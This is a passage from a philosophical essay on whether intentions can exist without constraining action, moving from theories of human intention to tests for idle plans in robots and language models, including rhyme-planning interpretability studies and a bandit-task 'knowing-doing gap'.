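- She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way then would make the outcome more likely.
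- If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and belief would get her started on that behaviour without further practical reasoning.

The desire is the intention, and the other two conditions describe the setting it needs. The desire's motivational force is its strength multiplied by how much the behaviour would raise the chance of satisfying it. Suppose the traveller's desire to be home tonight has a strength of 10, and taking a cab would raise her chance of getting there from 10% to 90%. The force is 10 × 0.8, or 8. Her desire to stay in a warm room has a strength of 5, and sitting still is sure to satisfy it, so its force is 5. The desire to be home has more force, so she takes the cab.

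If the desire to stay had a strength of 9, she would remain in her chair. Sinhababu would then deny that she intended to leave, because on his view a desire too weak to cause the action is not an intention. His view also implies, as Broome holds, that the person lying in bed does not yet intend to get up. The desire-belief view is therefore stricter about conduct control than the planning theory, on which intentions only "normally" control what people do. It leaves no room for the strong form of non-constraining intention.

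Sinhababu's theory places much weaker requirements on deliberation. Sinhababu thinks the familiar effects of intention on an agent's thinking come from general facts about desires and beliefs. Desires direct attention to whatever might satisfy them, which explains why people who intend an end start looking for means. For example, someone may know everything she needs to work out how to enter her house without a key, but she works it out only when she is locked out. No special explanation is needed for why people don't keep reconsidering their intentions, because they rarely reconsider any of their attitudes unless something prompts them to.

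Sinhababu explains why intentions exclude rival plans by appealing to beliefs about what one will do. In one example, Mike believes at eight in the morning that at noon he will form an intention to go to the library and will go. He does not yet want to go, but he still will not seriously plan to be anywhere else at noon, just as someone who believes he will not be Pope at noon cannot intend to issue a papal bull then. People who already have an intention usually believe they will act on it, and this belief rules out other plans in the same way.

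Exclusion should then fail when the belief is missing, as in the video game. The player wants to hit each target, believes that steering will make a hit more likely, and steers, so she intends to hit both. She does not believe that she will hit target 1, so she does not give up on target 2. In a similar example from Sinhababu, a basketball player shoots from beyond the halfway line just before time runs out. He expects to miss, but his teammates would be upset to hear that he had not intended the ball to go in.

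The explanation is less convincing for ordinary plans. A traveller who predicts that she will oversleep on Sunday can set an alarm, because predicting her own conduct doesn't rule out other options while she thinks she can change it. She also thinks she can change whether she flies, so it is unclear why believing that she will fly makes her turn down the dinner, when she could accept the dinner and stop believing that she will fly. Mike is different because he regards the intention he expects at noon as something that will happen to him.

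Sinhababu answers that the beliefs are exactly as firm as the intentions. On her way to the bar, Tanya changes her mind from vodka to tequila and back, and her belief about what she will order changes too. When she firmly intends to accept an excellent job, she firmly believes that she will. But we would see the same pattern if the intention were holding the belief in place, rather than the other way round.

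The two theories also disagree about stability. Bratman builds resistance to reconsideration into intention itself. For Sinhababu, an intention is as stable as the desire it consists of, so some intentions resist reconsideration more than others. A hungry man's intention to eat three pies may not outlast the first pie. Similarly, Susie intends to leave Robert, who steals her money to buy cocaine. She already knows exactly how he will plead with her and how blue his eyes are, so she learns nothing new when he does plead, but seeing him strengthens her desire and she decides to stay.

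Sinhababu also accepts that, although our desires direct our attention, there could be creatures whose desires do not, and he uses this to explain how a creature might act without believing that it was acting. It seems to follow that such a creature could intend to fly home without ever wondering about cabs or noticing a clash with dinner. Its intention would control its conduct and do nothing else. The rational requirement might still apply to it, since Sinhababu does not offer his account as a theory of what makes action rational.

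His claim about human intentions is empirical, and it has opponents. In *The Will*, Carruthers discusses his 2025 book on explaining action, where he argues that cognitive science relies on a notion of intention that does not reduce to other states. Neuroscientists often study it under the name "prospective memory". He describes intentions as "cold", meaning that they have no feeling of their own, and says one of their signature properties is that they tend to sustain themselves and rule out competitors. If Carruthers is right, human intentions are not desires, although some other creature's might be.

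### Intending what someone else must do

Sinhababu writes about intending *that* something happen, which covers outcomes that depend on other people. The traveller might intend that her spouse meet her at the airport. She cannot drive there for him, so her intention cannot dispose her to do what she intends, and it may seem not to control her conduct.

But she sends him the flight number, avoids booking the car into the garage that evening, and reminds him if he sounds as though he has forgotten. Someone with no tendency to do any of this would only be hoping that he would turn up. She has less power to secure the outcome because it is up to him, but the intention constrains her own planning much as her intention to fly does.

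### Values consulted at every decision

Neuroscientists who study choice often suppose that people compare very different goods, such as food, money and leisure, on a single scale. Sripada (2026) defends this idea in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* and describes value as a quantity representing how good or bad an option is overall. The 2026 conference abstract *Beyond Deliberation* summarises his broader theory of agency, valuationism, as the view that action depends on values the agent consults at each decision, and that intentions explain little.

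Taken at face value, this view removes both conduct control and deliberative constraint. At six on Sunday, the traveller compares taking the cab with staying in her chair, using the value each has for her at that moment. If she values the cab more, she goes, and she would have gone even if she had decided nothing on Friday. Her Friday decision might remain as a state that does nothing. That is as close as any of these theories comes to the strong form, but a theorist who believed it would have little reason to call the state an intention, or to think that it existed. Valuationism in this form is easier to read as the claim that people have fewer intentions than they suppose.

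*Beyond Deliberation* objects that an agent guided only by value could not filter her options for consistency. Suppose dinner with her friend is worth 9 to the traveller, and an evening of hotel television is worth 2. A filter based on value would keep the dinner and remove the television. Bratman's filter removes the dinner, however good it would be, because it clashes with the flight. A valuationist could reply that missing the flight is worth −20 to her, so the dinner is really worth −11. That gives the right choice, but only after she has worked out the dinner's value, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary. According to the abstract, inconsistent options tend to drop out before the agent works out their value, but it reports no experiment to settle the matter.

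Sripada's article on value allows a less stark picture by separating the use of value in deciding from its use in learning. In a policy gradient method, a program starts with arbitrary probabilities of taking each action and raises or lowers them according to the rewards that follow. A program that learned rock, paper, scissors this way could end up playing each move a third of the time. Critics point out that these probabilities do not represent what any move is worth. Sripada replies that value had its effect earlier, during learning, when reward fixed the size and direction of every adjustment.

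In the same way, people might learn not to reconsider their plans. The traveller would then get up at six without comparing options, because sticking to plans had worked well in the past. On this version of valuationism, intentions would still constrain people, and value would explain why.

*Beyond Deliberation* proposes a compromise. A woman intends to pursue a career that she thinks suits her. Months later, she finds that the plan no longer motivates her, though she has neither reconsidered it nor learned anything decisive. The abstract suggests that processes in memory have been changing the plan while she was not thinking about it. The brain may replay past experiences and lower the value attached to the plan, or her feelings about it may become more negative. The plan may also lose detail, so that she remembers wanting a certain kind of career but not the particular job. The plan would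 then allow a similar job elsewhere, which it used to exclude.

This is the most realistic counterpart so far to the traveller who ordered the cab but had no tendency to leave. If the woman still turns down other careers because of a plan that no longer moves her, the plan constrains her deliberation without controlling her conduct. The abstract presents these effects on intentions as likely, based on what memory does in general. It also distinguishes changes to an intention from changes to related things, such as the reasons for it. Her intention may therefore still dispose her to act, with her disappointment masking that disposition.

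### Planning as simulation

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, another abstract from the same 2026 conference, disputes Bratman's account, in which an agent first settles on an end and then turns to the means. Its objection comes from reinforcement learning, which models how agents learn from the results of their choices. In the version relevant here, an agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. She plans by using these probabilities to mentally simulate each course of action and calculate what it would bring.

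Psychologists study this with tasks that have several stages. In an invented example, a player chooses between a red door and a blue one. The red door leads 70% of the time to a machine that pays out on 80% of plays, and otherwise to one that pays out on 20%. The blue door has the opposite odds. Her chance of a payout is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, behind the red door and 38% behind the blue. If she learns that the two machines have swapped payouts, she can simulate the outcomes and switch to the blue door at once. An agent who only remembered which door had paid would switch only after some losses. According to the abstract, such results are common in complex choice tasks and are evidence that people plan by simulation.

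If planning is simulation, it is a form of deliberation, so an intention cannot end deliberation before planning begins. The agent also selects means and ends together, because an end has value only through the steps that might lead to it. For example, someone reaching for a glass uses a single process to decide whether to have a drink and how to move her arm.

The traveller seems to be a counterexample, since she decided to fly before she had thought about how to reach the airport. The abstract allows for coarser or finer simulation, so perhaps she simulated the journey only roughly on Friday. But something has to connect what she did on Friday to what she does on Sunday. If she stores the result of the simulation and acts on it, she has a state that controls her conduct, even if it came at the end of her planning instead of the beginning. If she runs the simulation afresh whenever the subject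 comes up, she never settles on flying, so she has no intention to fly. The critique may be right that people do not choose ends before means, but it does not describe someone who has settled on an act and is unaffected by having done so.

### Intentions without requirements

In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues that intentions for the future create no rational requirements of their own. Any requirement comes either from what the agent is already doing or from her judgements about what she should do. His model of practical incoherence, adapted from Anscombe, is someone who repairs a water pipe with one hand while making holes in it with a pickaxe in the other. Two conflicting plans are incoherent in this way only if they at least threaten to produce actions that conflict with each other or with the agent's judgement.

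An intention often adds no requirement beyond those that already follow from the agent's judgement. If a woman judges that she ought to be in Paris in November, and she can get there only by buying a ticket in October, her judgement already requires her to buy it. To find a requirement that comes from the intention alone, we need an agent whose judgement does not favour what she intends. Tenenbaum borrows an example from Bratman. A driver approaching a fork where both roads are equally good decides in advance to go left, so that she won't dither with impatient drivers behind her. At the fork, she turns right for no particular reason. She arrives just as soon and has lost nothing.

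According to Tenenbaum, she need not have gone wrong, because she had sufficient reason to intend to go left and equally good reason to go right. One might object that if she had a reason to form the intention, she had a reason to carry it out, and if she had none, she should not have formed it. Tenenbaum replies that this confuses sufficient reasons with decisive ones.

According to Tenenbaum, deciding in advance could have helped the driver because intentions last until people act on them, unless something interferes. Her intention must last to save her from dithering, but she does not need a rule against dropping it. He accepts that, by the nature of intentions, someone who has formed one is more likely to do the act than not. Minimalism therefore removes the rational requirement but keeps conduct control, so it does not allow the strong form.

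Changing one's mind looks worse when it means losing something. Larry is choosing between becoming a professional footballer and becoming a stay-at-home father. He does not think either life is better, but they are not equally good either, since making one $200 cheaper would not make it the better choice. He decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and a net. The next day he changes his mind and stays at home with the children. He seems to have been foolish, and an obvious explanation is that he should have stuck to his intention.

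Tenenbaum tests this explanation with a second version of the story. Larry takes a phone call, thinks he hears that the team has dropped him, and reasonably gives up on football. Then he learns that he misheard and, without further thought, settles on fatherhood. The $200 is just as wasted, and Tenenbaum finds it hard to see Larry as any more or less rational than in the first version. But this time Larry had a good reason to drop his intention, and nothing requires him to take it up again. Our unease about the first version must therefore have another source. Tenenbaum suggests that we imagine Larry repeating this, losing $200 each time, until he is poor. That would be irrational, but for ordinary financial reasons. Similarly, accepting every drink at a party would be disastrous, but it does not follow that one should refuse each of them.

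Some people will see a difference between the two Larrys, since one lost his plan through an honest mistake while the other abandoned it. They can still think that only the second did something wrong. But Tenenbaum also argues that Larry may look back in old age on a happy life at home and correctly judge it no worse than the one he gave up. It is then hard to say what he lost through his supposed irrationality beyond the $200.

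Tenenbaum treats the requirement about means in the same way. Suppose a woman thinks Paris and London equally good for a holiday, intends to go to Paris, and does not buy the ticket she needs. She could have dropped Paris without fault, so at most she must either buy the ticket or give up the plan. This is very close to Broome's relative requirement, which she can also satisfy either way. Tenenbaum and Broome disagree about where the requirement comes from. Tenenbaum derives it from her other reasons, since an intention she cannot carry out can only leave her worse off.

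Broome and Tenenbaum also disagree about Larry. According to Tenenbaum, Broome thinks someone in Larry's position is rational as long as he repudiates his earlier intention. Tenenbaum thinks he need only stop pursuing football. If Tenenbaum is right, an intention can stop constraining a person even if she never repudiates it.

Tenenbaum calls this a partial defence. He sets aside most arguments that base requirements on the ends planning serves, such as coordination and self-governance. Bratman's argument is of this kind. Tenenbaum does sketch a reply, which is that people have these ends among many others, so the ends can give them reasons to stick to a plan, but it is hard to see how they could produce a strict requirement.

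### Can deciding create a reason?

A defender of constraint might avoid all this by treating an intention as a reason to do what one intends, but this view faces Broome's bootstrapping objection. If the traveller's reasons for staying weigh 10 and her reasons for flying weigh 8, deciding to fly would only have to add a reason weighing 3 to make the worse choice the better one.

If the added reason were so small that it only ever broke ties, it would hold the driver to the left fork without justifying many bad decisions. But it would not hold Larry to football, because he is not facing a tie, and small differences such as $200 do not affect how the two careers compare. Only a large reason could keep him in football, and a reason that large would let people justify quite serious mistakes by deciding to make them.

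Even if intentions are not themselves reasons, they can still affect what people have reason to do. Someone who intends to go to Paris buys a non-refundable ticket, takes French lessons and tells a friend there when to expect her, and each can change how Paris compares with London. Tenenbaum adds that if she can predict that she will go, she has a reason to buy a cheap ticket early. An idle intention would have none of these effects, because it would not lead her to prepare and would give her no grounds for predicting that she would go.

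People also often feel bound by a decision they have made, apart from any reasons they could list. This feeling could be an awareness of a requirement like Broome's, or it could be how it feels to be in a self-sustaining state of the kind Carruthers describes. But it is a poor guide to intention in general. Being committed to a goal, in the everyday sense, means endorsing it and keeping to it as circumstances change, as well as having settled on it. Larry may have felt this kind of commitment to football, but drivers hardly ever feel it about a left turn. A driver can intend to turn left, and do so, without feeling that her decision has authority over her.

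## What would show that an artificial agent has an intention that does not constrain it?

A driver who decides to go left but turns right can tell us what she had decided. We accept that people form intentions, so the only doubt is whether she formed this one. With a machine, we can also doubt whether it forms intentions at all.

Suppose a household cleaning robot has an entry in its memory that reads "wash the windows on Sunday". On Sunday the robot vacuums, as it does every day, and never goes near the windows, though nothing is in its way and nobody has cancelled the job. The entry might be an intention that fails to constrain the robot, or it might be just stored text with no influence on what the robot does.

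### Three grounds for attributing an intention

One reason to attribute an intention to a machine is to predict and explain its behaviour. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who could not predict the moves of the program AlphaGo from its code and had to ask what a rational opponent would do to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and it works whether or not anything inside AlphaGo corresponds to wanting to win. The stance is unnecessary for a toaster, because we can predict what a toaster will do from knowing what it is for.

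A machine might also have an internal state that functions as an intention. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), whether AI systems have beliefs and other stable states of this sort is largely an empirical matter. The paper imagines a critic who accepts talk of a machine's goals as a useful heuristic but insists that the machine is only a mechanism. Finding such a state would answer this critic better than further clever behaviour would. Merely describing the machine in mental terms would not answer him at all, because claims about artificial intentionality need independent support from theory and evidence, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

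Finally, one can write down a formal definition of intention and check whether the machine meets it, but there is no agreed definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions a textbook on multi-agent systems that calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

Courts mostly go by behaviour. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case that Gervais and Nay discuss in *The Phantom Agent*, a man claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, so the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding whether the system has a mind. This approach is sensible for what machines do, but it helps little with the robot's entry, because a court has no responsibility to allocate when a plan has not harmed or misled anyone.

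### Can a machine intend anything?

In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers cannot have intentions, an argument Berkich reconstructs in *Machine Intentions* (2018). She held that intending to do something involves thinking "I shall do it" and endorsing that thought. No description of the thinker can replace "I" in the thought. Oedipus, for example, can demand that the killer of Laius be found without realising that he is asking for his own capture. Baker held that no amount of third-person information about oneself compels a first-person thought, and that a computer has only such information and rules for transforming it.

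If Baker is right, the robot's entry is not an intention, whether the plan is idle or the robot washes the windows every Sunday.

Berkich replies that Baker asks too much even of people, since a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing from a sabre-toothed tiger might well get eaten. Berkich also thinks her idea of a program fits a wind-up toy car that follows the notches on a disk, but not a machine that learns about its surroundings through sensors or runs code that no person wrote.

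Berkich therefore prefers Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention if a favourable attitude and a belief cause the action in the right way. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the obstacles and worked out their own routes. Berkich considers this a very crude way of forming an intention, and admits that showing that a computer can have attitudes and beliefs would take further argument.

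This reply allows for machine intentions, but only those with which a machine acts. A rover's map and destination caused it to drive around a rock, whereas the entry about the windows has caused nothing. Davidson's account of acting with an intention therefore does not apply to that entry, just as it did not apply to his man with the squirrel house. Baker's account excludes machines but, oddly, allows idle intentions in people more readily. Under that account, someone could intend to wash the windows by thinking "I shall wash the windows" every morning and endorsing the thought, without ever doing anything about it.

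### Reasons for a chosen action

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of acting for a reason into a test of intention. The test supposes that a different action were also guaranteed to cause an outcome of what the agent did. If that other action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. For instance, Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

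The robot's vacuuming can serve as a numerical example. Suppose its program gives a clean floor a value of 10 and the battery power used a cost of 3. Vacuuming also makes a noise, which the program values at 0. Vacuuming is then worth 7 in total and staying on the charger is worth 0. We can now see what staying on the charger would be worth if someone guaranteed one of the outcomes of vacuuming:

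| Guaranteed outcome | Value of staying on the charger | At least as good as vacuuming (7)? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Clean floor | 10 | Yes |
| Noise | 0 | No |

The robot intends the clean floor, and the noise is a side effect.

In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, which is its rule for what to do in each situation, and let π′ be another policy it could have followed. U is the agent's utility, E is the expected value, and Y is a set of outcomes. Write U(Y←π) for the agent's utility when Y is fixed to turn out as it would under π, whichever policy the agent follows. In this simplified notation, the main condition for intending Y is that some alternative π′ satisfies

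E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U(Y←π)]

For the clean floor this gives 7 ≤ 10, which is true. For the noise it gives 7 ≤ 0, which is false.

A second condition is that no smaller set of outcomes would pass the test. Without it, the noise could be included with the clean floor, since guaranteeing both would also make staying on the charger worth 10. The clean floor passes alone, so this condition excludes the noise.

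The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill. Suppose each benefit is worth £40 to her and the gift costs £60, so giving is worth £60. If she were sure to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth £40, so she would still give. If she were sure of two, keeping it would be worth £80, so she would not give. Each benefit belongs to a pair that passes the test, though no benefit passes alone, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which comes with the donation but is worth nothing to her.

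The same test does not detect an intention in the entry about the windows. It holds outcomes fixed as they are under the robot's actual policy, which leaves the windows dirty. We can use it to ask whether the robot vacuumed in order to leave the windows dirty, but not whether the robot intends clean ones. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An idle plan leads to no decision that could be such a cause.

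This omission is deliberate, since they distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future. They say their definition still captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy also commits its later decisions. That is true of a plan the robot will follow, but if washing the windows were part of the robot's policy, the plan would control its conduct and would not be idle.

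However, the test can detect some weaker forms of non-constraining intention, and it completely misses only plans that influence no action. Suppose that on Friday the robot orders sponges because its model predicts that it will use them to clean the windows on Sunday. If the windows were certain to be clean anyway, it would have no reason to order them. If we treat the order as the robot's decision, the test implies that the robot intended clean windows, even if on Sunday it has no tendency to wash them. The robot would then be like the traveller who ordered a cab and then felt no inclination to leave.

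Some definitions deliberately exclude idle intentions. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists requirements that a legal definition of intent should meet, including performance and commitment. Under the performance requirement, someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket but has not yet bought it does not intend to win the lottery, because otherwise nothing would separate an intention from a daydream. The commitment requirement separates an intention to bring something about later from a mere plan.

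Ashton credits the performance requirement to Bratman, but it fits the planning theory badly, since on Friday the traveller already intends to fly on Sunday, before she has done anything about it. The requirement may suit a court that has to judge conduct. But a definition that requires action or commitment cannot help us find out whether an intention could lack them.

### What the robot would do

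Ward and colleagues also offer a test that needs no access to the agent's beliefs or utility. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. They apply the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in front of a program trained on such levels, the program ignored it and carried on to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another program, trained with the coin in many places, did change its route, so it passed the test.

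We could test the cleaning robot by washing the windows ourselves on Saturday. On Sunday the robot would vacuum exactly as before, so it would fail the test, just as a robot with no entry in its memory would. Dennett's intentional stance gives the same result, because attributing to the robot an intention to wash the windows doesn't improve any of our predictions about what it does.

But a good interpreter also considers what the robot would do in other circumstances. Perhaps it would wash the windows if the vacuuming were already done, in which case another goal has been keeping it from doing so. Engineers can check this by restoring the robot to the same state and rerunning Sunday with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a person. If the robot washes the windows in some of these runs, the plan has at least some control over what it does. If it never does, that is evidence that the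 plan has no effect, but it is equally good evidence that the robot doesn't intend to wash the windows.

Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with the utility-based definition if the agent always chooses the best policy, however its environment changes, and switches policies only when another is strictly better. Few real systems are likely to meet these conditions, and the test may attribute intentions to anything that adapts its behaviour. Even a successful test can be hard to interpret, because a change meant to guarantee one outcome may also affect the agent's beliefs or goals, as the team's trials with the language model GPT-4 suggest.

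### Five measures of intentional action

A newer proposal does without goals and utilities as well. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, start from neuroscientific work on intention and use information theory to define five measures. All five need only a record of events and of what the agent did:

- Conflict is how uncertain the agent's next action remains given what is happening around it. If a robot is equally likely to vacuum or mop whatever is going on, the conflict is one bit.
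- Control measures action in spite of distractions. Suppose a robot vacuums half the time overall, but only an eighth of the time when the television is on. If it vacuums with the television on, the measure gives log₂(0.125 ÷ 0.5), or −2 bits, which counts as two bits of resistance.
- Memory is how much the agent's past actions reveal about its next one.
- Endogeny is high when no single event reveals much about the next action.
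- Complexity is what events reveal together but not separately. Suppose a robot vacuums only when exactly one of two residents is at home, and each is independently at home half the time. Knowing where one of them is tells us nothing, but knowing where both are settles the matter.

On this view, intentional action scores highly on all five measures, and an action can be more or less intentional. No single measure is enough. For example, an agent that chose its actions by rolling a die would score highly on conflict but low on memory and complexity.

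Two robots could be identical except that only one has the entry about the windows. If nothing reads the entry, both produce the same record of events and actions. The five measures depend only on that record, so they give the same results for both robots, however much data we collect. Pandžić and colleagues describe commitment as "a mode of control over actions", and this is the only kind of commitment their model can detect.

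Treating intention as a matter of degree is still useful for the weaker cases, because a plan might influence a robot's actions a little without determining them. However, a low score could mean either that a plan was having a weak effect or that there was no plan. We also don't know yet how well the measures work, because the authors have not tested them. They predict that agents that use a model of their environment will score higher on memory, endogeny and complexity than agents that only react to it.

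### A plan that nothing consults

Behaviour alone cannot reveal an idle plan, so we have to look inside the robot. An engineer can delete the entry, or change "windows" to "gutters", then restart the robot from the same state and compare its behaviour. If the behaviour stays the same in every condition she tries, and she finds no part of the program that reads the entry, she has good evidence that the plan is idle.

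A plan can also be dormant. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an intention may have no effect for months until a change in the world makes it relevant. It argues that an agent therefore needs a way to judge when an intention should become active, and that this judgement can lead it to hold back. If the robot checks its entry every Sunday and leaves the windows alone when it detects rain, it has consulted the plan. An engineer who tested it only on wet Sundays might wrongly conclude that the plan was idle.

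The plan might also have effects without leading to action. Bridewell describes a model in which an intention passes through three levels. Someone who wants a pen first has an abstract intention to pick one up, then an intention to pick up a particular pen, and finally a motor intention that guides her hand. The robot's entry could be an intention at the top level that is no longer connected to the levels below.

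Even then, the plan to wash the windows could affect what the robot attends to. Bridewell gives the example of a driver who misses her exit because she is intent on changing the radio station. If the robot's camera kept returning to the windows, the plan would be influencing the robot even though the robot never washed them.

Suppose the engineer rules all this out, so that nothing depends on the entry. The earlier argument from functional role then makes it hard to say why the entry is an intention rather than a forecast that the robot will wash the windows, or a plan it once simulated and set aside. The programmer may have named the file "intentions", but she could rename it "forecasts" without changing anything the robot does.

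Suppose instead that the entry does have some effect. If it leads the robot to keep Sunday free, order sponges or start washing, it constrains the robot in a familiar way. But its only effect might be that when the owner asks about Sunday, the robot answers that it will wash the windows. This effect is not a constraint, because the entry does not dispose the robot to wash anything, rule out other jobs or require it to work out how to do the job. However, a forecast could produce the same answer, so the effect does not show that the entry is an intention.

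The main difficulty in showing that a machine has a non-constraining intention is telling the intention apart from a forecast, because the effects that would most clearly distinguish the two are constraints.

The owner could also ask the robot why. People support a forecast with evidence and an intention with reasons for the act. If the robot answers that it usually washes the windows on Sundays, it is treating the entry as a forecast. If it answers that the windows are dirty and that this job matters more than the gutters, the entry looks more like a decision. But a program could produce that answer without comparing the two jobs, so we need to know where the entry came from.

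### Where the plan came from

The best argument for an idle intention is based on its history. Suppose the robot's log records that on Thursday it compared washing the windows with clearing the gutters, chose the windows, and stored the result as Sunday's job. On Friday, a faulty software update broke the connection between its stored plans and the rest of the program. The entry still came from a choice between two jobs, whereas a forecast would have come from evidence about what the robot was likely to do, and an imagined plan from a simulation that ended without a choice.

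According to Bridewell, one way intentions help with planning is by storing the results of deliberation. He adds that remembering those results is of little use to someone who is not committed to them. However, an agent might still have an intention even if it is not useful.

The case is stronger if the robot has carried out a thousand earlier entries from the same store and other robots of the same model are washing windows this Sunday, because we can then say what the entry would normally do. The entry is like the smoke alarm with a flat battery, and the engineer has evidence from other units of the same design, which we lack for human intentions.

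However, an agent can rank its options without settling on one. The robot may have scored the windows higher than the gutters on Thursday morning, then compared the two again that afternoon as though it had stored no result. In that case, it would be hard to say that it had settled on the windows. If it didn't compare them again because it had already stored an answer, that answer constrained its deliberation, at least until Friday.

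The history therefore gives the strongest grounds for calling a plan an intention if the plan once constrained the robot and then stopped. Lumer similarly allows some states to count as intentions after they lose a function. The case is weaker for a plan that never constrained the robot, because the choice alone would have to make it an intention, even though that choice had no effect on what the robot considered next.

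The appeal to normal function also fails if the manufacturer never connected the store of plans to anything in any of its robots. The designers may have meant the entries to guide action, but no entry ever did. If a factory made smoke alarms without sensors, we would probably call them dummies, even if the designers had meant them to detect smoke.

A system that learns may not even have been given a purpose by a designer. Gervais and Nay compare training an AI system to growing something rather than building it. Nobody may have decided which of the system's internal states would store plans. The nearest equivalent to a normal function would come from training. If states of a certain kind guided the system's choices, and training preserved them because those choices earned reward, then a state of the same kind that later guided nothing could count as a defective intention. Without such a history,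 only the wording of a sentence like "I will wash the windows on Sunday" suggests that it expresses an intention. Language models write such sentences easily, so it takes experiments to find out whether the plans they state affect what they do.

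## Do language models form plans that fail to govern what they do?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nothing in that process requires the model to settle on anything in advance. Suppose it writes "I will check the figures first" and then goes straight to an answer. It might have had an intention that did not constrain it, or an ordinary intention that it revised. A stronger tendency might also have defeated an ordinary intention, as laziness can defeat a person's intention to get out of bed. Or the sentence may have expressed no intention, like an actor's line about leaving for Moscow.

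### Planning a rhyme

The best evidence that models plan at all comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced which internal features (patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts) had led it to write "rabbit". Some were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Features for "habit" were active there too.

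Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, the model normally ended on "night", but with the "green" feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only when made at the line break.

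This plan constrains the model in two of the ways that the traveller's does. It controls how the line ends, and it leads the model to choose means to that ending, since the "rabbit" features also helped to select the earlier word "like".

The "habit" features are more relevant here because they resemble a plan that failed to govern: they were active, yet the line did not end in "habit". But "habit" did shape the line once "rabbit" was suppressed, so it had been able to do so all along. It was a defeated plan, or perhaps a back-up like the borrower's laptop. Perhaps neither word was an intention at the line break, since the model may not yet have settled between them.

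The tracing method starts from the word the model wrote and works back to whatever helped produce it, so it would miss an idle plan, which has no effect on what the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They say their tools may have missed some planned words, or the model may not always plan.

Whether a planned rhyme affects the words before it seems to depend on the model's size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered rhyme features in models of several sizes. The words before the rhyme changed more than random variation would explain in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests whether a line leads up to its ending by removing the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model supply that word again. If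 the new word still belongs to the right rhyme family, the remaining words were probably leading up to that rhyme.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for rhyme plans in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found none. Inserting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin also replaced the model's whole internal state at the line break with the state from a matching poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These small models seem to improvise, so they seem to have no plan rather than a plan that fails to affect what they write. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on the earlier finding, not a refutation, and acknowledges that a plan could exist in a form his feature search cannot detect.

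A probe is a simple program trained to read information from a model's internal activity. It can detect information that the model never uses, so it could in principle find a plan that has no effect on what the model does. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes found information about the coming rhyme concentrated at the end of the first line and at the line break. Probes did clearly better at the line break than at later positions only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. However, a probe may just be detecting the sound of the word that ended the first line. Researchers have to intervene on the model's internal activity to show that the information is a plan.

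### Correct reasoning and the wrong button

The rhyme plans never appear in the text. In other experiments the model writes out its reasoning, but its action does not seem to follow from that reasoning.

A bandit task offers a player several buttons. Each pays a random reward around a fixed average that the player does not know, so a good player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as pressing the ones that have paid well. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to follow a standard rule for this. In the version the model wrote out, each button gets the value

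average reward + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where n is how often the player has pressed that button and t is the number of presses so far. An untried button has n = 0 and therefore an infinite value, so the rule sends the player to untried buttons first.

The model played 64 games of 50 presses each, and 87% of its calculations identified the right button. Yet when its calculation was correct, it pressed the button the rule favoured only 21% of the time, and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap.

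Although this looks like a plan to follow the rule that fails to control the button presses, in the one response printed in full the model did exactly what it had concluded it should do. It had pressed only blue and green. It gave the other buttons an infinite value and remarked that it would explore them later. Then it mistakenly concluded that green had the highest value, and pressed green.

The remark about exploring later is a better candidate for an idle plan, since it concerns the future. But as Schmied and colleagues describe the set-up, each new prompt lists the earlier presses and rewards without the earlier reasoning. If the remark expressed an intention, that intention was lost before it could constrain the next press or any later one.

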